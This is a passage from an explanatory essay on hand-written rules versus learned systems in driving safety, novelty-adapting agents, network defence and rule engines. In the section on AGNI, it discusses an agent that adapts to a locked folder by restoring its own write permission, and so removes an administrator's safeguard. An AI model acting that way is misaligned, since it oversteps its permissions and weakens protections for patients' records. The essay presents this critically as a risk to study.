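In traffic, the car works out a limit on its acceleration for each nearby car and obeys the strictest. These limits never conflict, because each one only sets a maximum. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a designer could easily lose this property. If the car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. The penicillin specialists' default rules conflicted in much the same way, but the car's designers chose rules that cannot conflict.

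### What the proof takes for granted

The guarantee holds only if the values in the formula are right. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 63 m |
| The front car stops instantly, for example by hitting a wall | 88 m |
| The rear car takes 2 seconds to respond | 106 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² | 129 m |

Suppose the road is icy and the rear car can brake at only 2 m/s², but its software still uses 4 m/s². The software follows its rule exactly and keeps a gap of 63 metres, but in the worst case the car hits the stationary car in front at about 16 m/s.

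Engineers can't avoid this by choosing extreme values for everything. If they assume that the front car can stop instantly, their car has to treat every moving car as if it were parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption, and they want regulators to decide what drivers may assume about each other. That seems right, since the values determine how much risk other people bear, but a road can still be too slippery for cars to brake as the values assume. The formula turns part of the qualification problem into a short list of quantities that engineers can debate and measure.

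The formula also assumes that the rear car detects the front car and measures its distance and speed correctly. Slow detection adds to the response time, and one extra second adds 43 metres to the safe distance (third row of the table). If the sensors miss the front car, the software has no distance to compare with the safe one, so the rule does not trigger, just as the hospital's warning did not appear after the drug codes changed.

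Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing separately. They propose detecting each object with at least two independent subsystems, and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing. This approach needs less data because the subsystems' small error probabilities multiply. If each of two subsystems makes a dangerous mistake in one hour out of 32,000, and the mistakes are independent, both make one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The weak point is the assumption of independence, since fog affects both cameras and lidar, and two classifiers may fail on the same strange object when neither training set contains anything like it.

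Later work has examined the rules more closely. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states as a theorem in a formal model that the following distance is safe, and does the same for a similar distance between two cars that meet head-on in one lane. With the values above for both cars, the head-on distance is about 175 metres. The paper treats the two situations separately and assumes that a car must stop completely before it shifts into reverse. Such work can find errors in the logic of the rules, but it can't establish that a real car has recognised which of the two situations it is in.

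### The crash in Tempe

A crash in 2018 shows how written rules can make a classifier's mistakes worse. On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car running the company's own driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a main road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before impact from the car's own data.

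| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
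| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian when the car was about 107 metres away, travelling at 44 mph (20 m/s). The car could have stopped in about 69 metres with a one-second delay and moderate braking at 4 m/s². But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and several written design decisions depended on that classification.

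The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal assigned to each category. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. It also gave no goal to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from the movement of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions to predict its path. Each time it reclassified a woman who was walking steadily across the road, it therefore treated her as a new object that had not yet moved.

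The NTSB gives three reasons for the failed prediction: the software misclassified her, discarded her past positions, and did not assume that pedestrians might cross anywhere. These did not contribute equally. Adding a goal for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk would not have helped by itself, because the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Keeping her past positions would probably have helped even with the wrong labels, since any object that moves steadily towards the car's lane is a reason to slow down. The classifier's errors might have done no harm if the rules had depended less on the labels.

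Another written rule took away most of the remaining time. When avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber's engineers had added the delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If a collision was still unavoidable after that second, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, but it would not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 m/s², the software's limit, as soon as it detected the emergency, it would have hit her at less than 20 mph, ignoring the time the brakes need to reach full force.

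The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a video on her phone, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber's poor safety management, including its weak supervision of operators, contributed. The NTSB notes that people are consistently bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails. A human operator is therefore a poor substitute for a missing rule, especially if the system gives no warning when the operator needs to take over.

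A pedestrian in the middle of the road was also a known danger rather than an unknown unknown. Uber's cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally met people crossing there, and their training covered such encounters. But the part of the software that predicted paths did not include this knowledge. A hospital could have the same problem if every nurse knew that the refrigerator was unreliable but nobody told the engineers.

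Uber's team had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking because its radar might interfere with their own. When a British testing organisation recreated the crash with a standard car of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. Volvo's simple, single-purpose system would have been a useful backup.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake hard even when that can only soften an impact. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. Most of these repairs were to written rules, which engineers could fix because they could find the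 faulty ones in the code, though they did so after the woman had died.

### Written and learned planners on ordinary roads

The Tempe software failed at both perception and planning. Researchers can study planning alone by giving a program the correct positions of everything around the car, which removes the grounding problem. nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, does this.

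nuPlan tests driving programs in two ways. In an open-loop test, the program predicts the path that a human driver took, and its predictions don't affect the recording. In a closed-loop test, the program steers a simulated car for 15 seconds, so its mistakes affect what happens next. Closed-loop scores run from 0 to 100 and reward progress, comfort and keeping a safe distance. A collision that is the car's fault usually reduces the score to zero.

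Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared several planners on 1,118 such situations. Their simplest hand-written planner was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from more than twenty years earlier that follows the centre of a lane and sets the acceleration to

a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

where a is the maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the target speed, s the distance to the car ahead and s* the margin to keep. The exponent δ controls how soon the car eases off as it approaches its target speed. With a = 1 m/s², v = 10 m/s, v₀ = 15 m/s, δ = 4, s = 20 metres and s* = 10 metres, the result is 1 − 0.20 − 0.25 = 0.55 m/s², so the car speeds up gently. If the gap shrinks to 10 metres, the result is −0.20 m/s² and the car begins to slow down.

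This formula scored 77 when the other cars reacted to the planner and 76 when they replayed their recorded movements. The best learned planner scored 72 and 73. Dauner and colleagues then built a better hand-written planner, PDM-Closed. It tries the formula at five target speeds and three positions across the lane, which gives 15 possible paths. It simulates each path for four seconds, with everything else moving at its present speed, and chooses the one with the best score. If the chosen path would lead to a collision within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop. PDM-Closed scored 92 and 93 on the same two tests.

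The learned planners were much better at predicting what a human driver would do, but their small errors added up. When a car drifts slightly from the human's path, it reaches a position that may not be in the training data, so the planner's next prediction is worse, and eventually the car may leave the road. A formula that steers back to the centre of the lane does not have this problem.

Still, the comparison favours hand-written planners. PDM-Closed chooses paths with a scoring function that closely resembles the test's own. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, warns that the simulated traffic follows a formula similar to IDM, so planners that make the same assumptions may have an unfair advantage. PDM-Closed also can't change lanes, and it is far from an expert system, since its designers wrote down a little geometry and some preferences rather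 than a large body of knowledge about traffic.

A hybrid version of PDM-Closed won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams, and all the leading entries combined learned predictions with written rules. In the winning design, however, the learned part raised the score for predicting human drivers without changing the driving, as Dauner and colleagues point out. It altered only the part of the planned path more than two seconds ahead, while the simulator steered by the first two seconds.

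### The same planners in rare situations

PDM-Closed could score 92 without changing lanes, so most of the test situations must have been easy. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) therefore added difficulties to nuPlan's recordings. The resulting test, interPlan, has 80 situations, ten of each type: construction zones, accident sites, pedestrians who step into the road, parked cars to squeeze past, parked cars to overtake through the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. None of the planners had trained on these situations.

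| Planner | Type | Ordinary situations | Rare situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Written | 92 | 42 |
| IDM | Written | 77 | 31 |
| IDM with a lane-change rule | Written | 75 | 31 |
| DTPP | Learned scoring of sampled paths | 73 | 25 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 25 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 4 |

The written planners kept their lead, but none of the planners did well. PDM-Closed's score of 42 overstates how well it drove. More than half of that score comes from the lane-change situations, where it scored 62 each time for driving safely and comfortably, even though it never reached the lane it was supposed to reach. If those situations had counted as failures, its overall score would have been about 19.

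PDM-Closed scored zero at the accident sites, where it stopped behind the crashed cars and waited. Its perception was perfect, so it had the exact position of every car, but its rules didn't distinguish a wreck from a car about to move off. A human driver sees two cars jammed together and realises they won't move. Even perfect sensors don't solve the grounding problem if the vocabulary has only "vehicle" for both a wreck and a working car.

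More sophisticated written rules sometimes performed worse. When pedestrians stepped into the road, plain IDM scored 66 and the more sophisticated PDM-Closed scored 48. PDM-Closed looked only two seconds ahead when it compared possible speeds, which in two situations left too little time to stop. In another, it swerved around the pedestrians at high speed instead of waiting for them.

Hallgarten and colleagues also let a language model choose once a second among five manoeuvres, such as "merge left", "overtake obstacle" and "stop and wait", while PDM-Closed planned the path. With a small version of the Llama model, this combination scored 53, the best result in the study. With a larger version it scored 48, and with GPT-3.5 it scored 40, slightly less than PDM-Closed alone. Language models that planned the path by themselves scored only 16 to 22. The combination still scored only 20 at the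 accident sites, where it often switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting until it was stuck.

With ten situations of each type, one success or failure can move a score by ten points, so the differences between the language models may be due to chance. The models are also several generations old, and learned planners have improved since. The scores show that in 2024 a planner's success on ordinary roads was a poor predictor of how it would cope with unusual ones, but they don't establish which approach produces better driving today.

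*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) uses interPlan's tools to build another 80 test situations, applying eight types of difficulty to each of ten starting points. It includes only situations that are dangerous but recoverable, because a crash that no planner could avoid can't be used to judge the planners. This makes the comparison fairer, but the test still covers only types of difficulty that somebody thought of. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues objected to such lists of scenarios in 2017, because engineers may tune a car to pass them without making it safer elsewhere.

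They had a similar objection to simulators. Suppose a simulator accurately predicts one planner's accident rate, and engineers then change the planner so that it very occasionally confuses human drivers. If the simulator doesn't model that confusion, it will miss the resulting accidents. nuPlan doesn't model it, because its other cars follow a simple formula.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

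Commercial driverless taxis have to cope with real drivers and imperfect sensors. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across a large part of the city. Some of Waymo's taxis there stopped at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo's explanation a few days later gives some idea of how its cars combine written conventions with human help. The cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers in California must. To be safe, a car sometimes asks a remote team to confirm its decision. Waymo said its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sent so many requests at once that replies were slow.

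So the cars had a rule for dark signals, and most of the time they detected when it applied. But the check also required somebody to be free to answer. Suppose ten people can each handle three requests a minute. They can easily deal with a few broken signals, but if a blackout produces 60 requests a minute, 150 cars are waiting after five minutes. Engineers would never see this failure by testing one car at one dark junction, because it depends on how many other cars are sending requests at the same time.

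## Can a hand-built system notice and adapt to something new?

A program with an explicit model can sometimes detect that the world has changed. The model predicts what each action will do, so if a prediction keeps failing, some written assumption has probably stopped being true. Waymo's cars had a rule for dark traffic lights, but the methods in this section are meant for changes that nobody wrote a rule for.

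*Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (Langley, 2022) treats adapting quickly to a sudden change as the same problem for hand-built and learned systems. It gives the example of a drone exploring the Amazon rainforest, where a spider's web may tangle one of its rotors, a large bird may attack it, or humidity may short-circuit its camera controller.

### From a failed prediction to a repair

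Suppose the hospital's model includes the rule that a closed refrigerator stays at 4°C overnight, and in the morning the thermometer reads 15°C. The program can look for a change to its assumptions that would explain the reading. Perhaps the power failed, somebody left the door open, or the thermometer is broken. Each explains the reading equally well, so the program needs another observation to choose among them. If an electric clock on the same circuit has stopped, a power failure is the likely cause.

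The program can consider only explanations that its designers gave it the means to express. Langley argues that some restriction of this kind is necessary, because an agent with little experience can't search through every conceivable model of the world. The agent's existing knowledge also narrows the search, as long as most of it is still correct.

### HYDRA and the heavy cart

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent of this kind called HYDRA. In one of its tasks, a simulation called CartPole++, HYDRA must keep a pole balanced on a cart for 200 steps by pushing the cart in one of four directions. Its designers modeled the physics in PDDL+, a planning language that can describe both the agent's actions and processes outside its control, such as the pole's fall. HYDRA uses this model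 to plan its pushes.

After seven normal rounds, the researchers made the cart ten times as heavy without telling the agent. HYDRA's model still had a 1-kilogram cart and a 10-newton push. If we ignore the pole, that push should accelerate the cart at 10 m/s² and move it 20 centimetres in 0.2 seconds. The heavier cart accelerates at 1 m/s² and moves only 2 centimetres in that time.

HYDRA measures the mismatch over a whole round with an inconsistency score:

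C = (1/n) × Σᵢ γⁱ × ‖observedᵢ − predictedᵢ‖

Here n is the number of recorded states, and ‖observedᵢ − predictedᵢ‖ is the distance between the observed and predicted positions of the cart and pole in state i. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later states less weight because small measurement errors build up during a round and would otherwise dominate the score. If C exceeds 0.009, a threshold the designers chose by experiment, HYDRA starts searching for a repair.

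It has a list of 14 quantities that it may change, each in steps of a fixed size. These are five of them.

| Quantity | Value in the model | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the cart | 1 | 1 |
| Mass of the pole | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Length of the pole | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Force of a push | 10 | 1 |
| Gravity | 9.81 | 1 |

HYDRA changes a quantity by one step, simulates the same pushes with the altered model, and recalculates C. It continues from the most promising candidates, favoring small repairs, until C falls below the threshold. In one run it added 9 to the cart's mass, which gave the correct value of 10 and reduced C to 0.0068.

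The search is manageable partly because HYDRA can assume that only one quantity has changed. If each quantity may move up to ten steps in either direction, there are 280 repairs that change a single quantity, but about 3 × 10¹⁸ possible combinations of values. HYDRA's general search, which allows combinations but tries promising ones first, took 19 seconds to find a repair for the heavy cart, compared with 1.34 seconds for the single-quantity search.

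Mohan and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that two independent faults rarely occur at once. That is reasonable for separate components, but they also leave out faults that cause other faults. A power cut in a hospital could both warm the refrigerator and silence its alarm.

Even with one fault, HYDRA may change the wrong quantity. If it left the cart unchanged and set the push to 1 newton, its model would also give an acceleration of 1 m/s², and this repair takes nine steps, the same number as the correct one. Only the way the pole pulls on the cart distinguishes the two. When the researchers made the pushes four times as strong, HYDRA sometimes made a wrong repair after one round and corrected it after later ones. This does no harm in a simulation, but in a hospital the next round would involve another patient.

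The table compares HYDRA's approximate scores, as percentages of the maximum, with those of a learned agent.

| Agent | Just after the change | Later |
|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 40 | 100, after as few as 6 rounds |
| Neural network that keeps learning | 20 | 40, after 300 rounds |

HYDRA's planner without the repair step also fell to about 40 percent but did not recover. The network was a standard deep Q-network, which learns by trial and error how good each push is in each situation.

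The comparison favours HYDRA because it began with the right equations and one wrong number, while the network had no equations. A network trained on carts of many weights would probably have coped better. Still, the result shows a benefit of explicit models. HYDRA could change its value for the cart's mass and keep the rest of its model, including gravity and the pole, and an engineer could read the repair and check it by weighing the cart.

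### Changes that HYDRA cannot repair

HYDRA can make repairs only by adjusting quantities that its designers listed. The list includes gravity and the force of each push, but not attraction between objects. One of the changes available in CartPole++ makes the pole attracted to nearby blocks. HYDRA might detect that its predictions were wrong, but it could at best adjust some other quantity until the errors shrank. Like the prescribing system, HYDRA has a fixed vocabulary, although it can change the numbers in it.

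A correct diagnosis may not help either. When the researchers raised gravity from 9.81 to 80 m/s², the pole became impossible to balance. HYDRA kept trying to repair its model, but no change to the model could make its pushes strong enough. In a high-stakes application, the system would need a rule for when to stop attempting repairs and call a person.

HYDRA also has to notice the change. In Science Birds, a version of the game Angry Birds, one of its detectors compares the score for each shot with a neural network's prediction. This detector had an AUROC of 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting the birds. But for five of the nine changes, including a new kind of bird and a storm that pushes birds off course, its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.55, hardly better than guessing. Another detector, which classifies the objects on the screen, labelled a new orange bird as a red one, though HYDRA could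 still play the game.

HYDRA can also take advantage of helpful changes. In a task based on Minecraft, the researchers increased the number of logs the agent gets from each tree. HYDRA detected the surplus after one round, revised its model and found a shorter plan, which raised its average score from about 10,000 to 15,000. An agent that checked its assumptions only after a failure would have kept cutting down more trees than it needed.

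Other groups built on the same idea. In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023), an agent learns symbolic rules about what its actions do, then stops learning once its behaviour is good enough. It starts again if the same rule makes a wrong prediction twice in a row, or if predictions from the same situation keep failing. The agent can therefore respond quickly, but it may also respond to chance errors. If noise makes a sound rule fail once in 20 uses, two given uses in a row will both fail about once in 400 times. A system that applies such rules 10,000 times a day would therefore restart learning needlessly about 25 times a day.

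Mohan and colleagues chose changes that they expected HYDRA to handle. This is a sensible way to test whether a mechanism works, but it can't show how HYDRA would respond to a surprise. Even on this evidence, they claim both detection and adaptation for only two of their eight types of change, and detection alone for two more.

### SAIL-ON

A fairer test needs changes that the designers don't know about. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran such a test from 2019 to 2023 in a programme called SAIL-ON, which Holder and colleagues describe in their introduction to a journal issue on open-world AI. Ten teams built agents, and six other teams invented changes to the agents' tasks without telling the builders. The tasks included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and image recognition.

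By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle eight types of change in three settings and a fourth of military interest. Holder and colleagues illustrate the types with chess.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
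| Interactions | Capturing an opponent's piece removes one's own piece too |
| Environment | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | A player must capture one of each type of piece to win |
| Events | Captured pieces return to the board after a delay |

In each trial, an agent worked on normal instances of a task until the evaluators introduced a change at a point it could not predict. The evaluators recorded how often the agent reported a change only after one had happened, how many instances it took to do so, and how often it raised a false alarm. They also compared its performance with that of a strong baseline agent that had no means of adapting. One measure was

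NRP = agent's performance after the change / baseline's performance before it

and another was

PTI = agent's performance after / (agent's performance after + baseline's performance after)

Suppose the baseline wins 80 percent of its games before the change and 30 percent afterwards, while the new agent wins 60 percent afterwards. Then NRP is 60/80 = 0.75, so the agent kept three quarters of the original performance. PTI is 60/90 ≈ 0.67, where 0.5 would mean the agent did no better than the baseline. PTI can be misleading by itself. An agent that wins 2 percent of its games when the baseline wins 1 percent also gets 0.67, although its NRP is only 0.025. The evaluators calculated both measures over all the instances after the change. Some evaluators also calculated them separately for the first or last tenth, because an agent may do badly at first but recover eventually, and in a hospital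 the first tenth matters most.

### How SAIL-ON's agents adapted

Results from the SAIL-ON agents don't show how well hand-built knowledge works alone. One agent, HYDRA, combines hand-written physics with search, a trained object classifier and a neural network that predicts scores. Another, described by Holder and colleagues, combines symbolic planning with computer vision and reinforcement learning, and starts to adapt when the results of an action differ from its planner's predictions.

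Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) designed their agent, Coltrane, to recognise important changes immediately and characterise them from few observations. According to Holder and colleagues, Coltrane automatically generates small probabilistic programs to find the smallest change to its model that explains its observations. In principle, it can therefore revise rules as well as numbers, but it must build any new rule from parts its designers supplied.

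*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, 2021) describes a Monopoly agent that does much less planning. It avoids making complete plans and adapts its choices as the game goes on. In an independent SAIL-ON evaluation, it was the best agent on most measures. Monopoly is so uncertain that a long plan may become useless within a round even when the rules stay the same, so an agent without such a plan loses less when the rules change.

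HYDRA's success fits one of SAIL-ON's main lessons, that performing well after a change did not depend directly on detecting it accurately. Some agents were resilient because their approach did not rely on whatever had changed. For example, when the researchers roughly doubled gravity in CartPole++, HYDRA's performance hardly fell, and it made no repairs. The programme also found that agents that could identify the type of change did not adapt much better.

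These findings weaken one argument for explicit models, that an agent must understand a change to cope with it. But a hospital may need to know what went wrong even when the agent can cope without knowing. If a refrigerator is slowly failing and a resilient system compensates by recommending higher doses, patients may do well for a while and nobody will call a repairer. A system that reported the fault would be safer, even if it didn't recover any faster.

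SAIL-ON's secrecy made the tests more realistic but also made the results hard for outside reviewers to check. The programme also found no clear way to measure in advance how difficult a change would be, so a good score may partly reflect easy changes. The builders did not know the changes, but the evaluators still had to think of them and program them into a simulator.

People are still better than AI agents at detecting and adapting to new situations. One research group built NovPhy, a collection of physical changes to the game Science Birds, and tested AI agents and people on it. Holder and colleagues report that the agents had improved at both skills but remained worse than the people.

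### Learned agents after a hidden change

Language models now carry out long computer tasks as agents, and they too can encounter hidden changes. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested seven models in a way that resembles SAIL-ON. Their program, AGNI, starts with a task that an agent has already completed by typing commands. It finds a condition that the successful attempt depended on, such as permission to write files in a certain folder, and changes it. The instructions and the test for success stay the same. AGNI keeps the new task only if the original solution fails and an adapted solution works.

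The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on one set of 140 tasks.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks, and its original score didn't reliably predict how much worse. GPT-5.4-mini started ahead of Kimi-2.6 but ended almost 13 points behind it. A hospital that compared systems only under normal conditions could easily choose the less adaptable one.

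When the instructions stated what had changed, the models regained an average of 72 percent of their lost performance. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out what was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both detected a change in about 80 percent of attempts. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 79 percent of attempts and revised its approach in 78 percent, compared with 55 and 47 percent for Grok-4.20. The weaker models more often repeated a method that had just failed.

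Diagnosis seems to matter more here than it did in SAIL-ON, probably because AGNI's task selection discards any change under which the original solution still works. This removes most opportunities for resilience. In fewer than 3 percent of attempts, agents avoided the change altogether and still succeeded.

Training on changed tasks helped a small model, Qwen3-8B, complete more of them in testing. After Singh and colleagues trained it on 8,000 ordinary tasks, it completed 57 percent of the original test tasks and 11 percent of the changed ones. When half of the training tasks contained a change, it completed 28 percent of the changed test tasks and about as many of the original ones as before. The gain may be smaller for other kinds of change, because the same program produced the changes for both training and testing. GPT-5.5 both generated the changes and judged the agents' behaviour,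 which may have introduced biases that the researchers' checks did not catch.

In a high-stakes setting, successful adaptation can be dangerous. Singh and colleagues give the example of a folder that has become read-only, and suggest that the agent could adapt by restoring its own permission to write there. That is fine if the change was an accident, but if an administrator locked the folder to protect patients' records, the agent would be removing a safeguard. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may complete a task through harmful actions or by breaking operational rules. A written rule about which permissions an agent may never change would help, and its writers would not have to anticipate why somebody had locked the folder.

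### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives learned systems unfamiliar interactive tasks. According to the foundation, the best score of any leading model when the test came out in March 2026 was 0.50 percent. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, the shared software that the foundation uses to connect models to the tasks. This improvement makes it hard to argue that learned systems cannot cope with unfamiliar tasks.

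These scores can't be compared with SAIL-ON's. An agent in SAIL-ON has already mastered its task and has to notice that something has changed, whereas an agent in ARC-AGI-3 has no earlier version of the task to compare with. SAIL-ON's measures also depend on how well a baseline agent does.

HYDRA could not begin an ARC-AGI-3 task until someone had written a model of the task, which would defeat the purpose of the test. Hand-built agents can repair a model after a small change, but their dependence on people to supply the model is a serious limitation. However, a high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not show that a learned system would notice a hidden change in a hospital before anyone was harmed.

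### Attack signatures and anomaly detectors

Computer networks face the same problem, and their attackers actively look for whatever the defenders left out. A traditional defence uses signatures, which are written descriptions of known attacks. A signature might match a particular sequence of bytes in a virus, or a hundred failed logins from one address within a minute. An alert from a signature is easy to understand because it identifies the attack. But signatures miss attacks that nobody has described yet, and an attacker who knows a signature can evade it much as the thief evaded the bank's transfer limit.

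Anomaly detectors, like the one that Dietterich's group tried on letters, need no description of a new attack to catch it. Their weakness is false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. The probability that an alert is real is

P(attack | alert) = d × r / (d × r + f × (1 − r))

where r is the share of events that are attacks, d is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless events that it flags.

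Suppose a hospital's network has a million events a day, and ten of them are part of attacks. A detector that catches 99 percent of attacks and flags 1 percent of harmless events will raise about 10 real alerts and 10,000 false ones, so only about one alert in a thousand is real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the hospital needs about 100 people working eight-hour days. Even if the detector caught every attack, the ratio would hardly change. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about one harmless event in 100,000.

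Unusual events are also often harmless. A new backup program may move more data in one night than the network normally carries in a week, while a thief with a stolen password may do only what a doctor would do. HYDRA has a simpler task because the laws of physics in its simulator stay the same until the researchers change something, whereas people on a real network start doing new things every day.

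Written knowledge can reduce false alarms. Suppose the hospital applies the detector only to the 10,000 daily events that involve the server that holds patient records, and that these include five of the ten attacks. The detector then raises about 5 real alerts and 100 false ones, so roughly one alert in 21 is real, and one person can check them all in about nine hours. But the hospital no longer looks for the other five attacks, and someone has to decide that they matter less.

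For some devices, engineers can list what is allowed instead of what is dangerous. If an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein, needs to communicate only with the pharmacy's server, a rule can block every other connection. This is a closed-world assumption, and here it makes the pump safer because the rule stops a new attack from any other machine, even if nobody has described that attack before. The rule does not stop an attacker who has taken over the pharmacy's server. Such a rule would be impractical for a doctor's laptop, since nobody can list in advance every website the doctor might need.

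## Can language models supply or use hand-built knowledge?

Language models can draft rules quickly, which could remove much of the slow, expensive work of building a knowledge base by hand. They can also read a doctor's note, whereas an inference engine needs someone to convert the note into facts first. But the engine applies its rules the same way every time and can show each step, so several groups have tried to combine the two.

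### From Cyc to s(CASP)

Lenat and Marcus suggested that Cyc could check a language model's statements, explain conclusions, and work out consequences that the model had missed. Cyc could also generate millions of obvious truths that hardly anyone writes down, such as that people believe cats can breathe, for training future models. The language model could help Cyc by translating English into CycL, Cyc's logical language.

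Lenat and Marcus tried using GPT-3, an early language model, to translate an English question into a logical formula for Cyc. The question was whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain day in 2022. The formula looked nearly right at first glance, but it had the date touching the object, left out "you", and gave several relations the wrong name or the wrong number of arguments. Lenat and Marcus thought that repairing such a formula might still be easier for Cyc than translating the English from scratch. Cyc can already turn its own assertions into English, so it could also give the model these sentences to translate and correct the results.

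Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, consider Cyc too complex and too closed for this role. They instead propose s(CASP), an open-source reasoner that works backward from a question, as MYCIN did. It has separate symbols for "the program cannot prove p" and "p is false".

s(CASP) can also reason from assumptions. Suppose a patient's file contains nothing about allergies, and the engineer has told the program that it may assume either answer. It then considers two possible worlds, one in which the patient is allergic and one in which she is not. It finds that penicillin is acceptable only in the second, and its explanation includes the assumption. The doctor still has to find out which world the patient is in, but at least the gap is visible.

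Tudor and colleagues rate s(CASP) against Lenat and Marcus's 16 requirements and two of their own, the ability to detect inconsistencies and the ability to consider several possible worlds. They conclude that it fully meets 17 of the 18, all except analogy, while Cyc fully meets seven and deep learning four. The ratings are their own, and they support them with small examples and earlier applications rather than a new experiment. Two of the ratings are hard to accept, because they give s(CASP) full marks for speed and breadth of knowledge but write in their conclusion that it still needs to run more efficiently and acquire a large store of common sense like Cyc's.

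The applications are better evidence. In a restaurant chatbot, a language model turns the customer's sentences into facts, and s(CASP) determines what to ask next and which restaurant to recommend. A Finnish company, Forsante, has used s(CASP) in a guide to treatment with the drug clozapine, and the guide is certified under the EU's medical-device rules. So the method can meet a regulator's requirements for a narrow medical task, though Tudor and colleagues report no results for patients.

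### One patient, three designs

Engineers can divide the work between a language model and a set of rules in at least three ways. Suppose a hospital's guideline forbids penicillin for allergic patients unless the allergy clinic has cleared them:

forbid_penicillin ← allergic ∧ not cleared

One patient's note reads, "Rash after penicillin as a child. Seen by the allergy clinic last year." The note doesn't show that the clinic ruled out an allergy, so she should not get penicillin until somebody checks.

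In the first design, a language model drafts the rule from the guideline, a pharmacist reviews it, and staff enter the facts about each patient. The model might write "seen_by_clinic" where the guideline says "cleared". If the pharmacist overlooks the error, the system will allow penicillin for this patient and for every other allergic patient who has visited the clinic.

In the second, people write the rule, and the language model only translates the patient's note into facts for the engine. If it translates "seen by the allergy clinic" as "cleared", the engine will correctly derive that nothing forbids penicillin. This mistake affects one patient, but the model could repeat it with every new note, and no pharmacist reviews each translation.

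In the third, the language model answers the doctor directly: "She can have penicillin, because the clinic has seen her." A checking program translates the answer and the note into logic and compares them with the rule. It will reject the answer if it translates the note correctly, but approve it if, like the language model, it confuses "seen" with "cleared". It can't check claims that its rules don't cover, such as "the penicillin is fresh".

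### Drafting the rules

Tax forms suit the first design well, because official instructions explain how to calculate each line. They are also expensive to program by hand. Direct File, the US tax authority's free filing system, took more than two years and $16 million to build.

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had language models turn tax forms and their instructions into a program of more than 10,000 lines. They wrote it in Lean, a language in which people can also prove statements about programs. Each calculated line of a form, which they call a cell, has its own function. One cell limits the deduction for state and local taxes. For 2025, unless the taxpayer is married and files separately, the limit is

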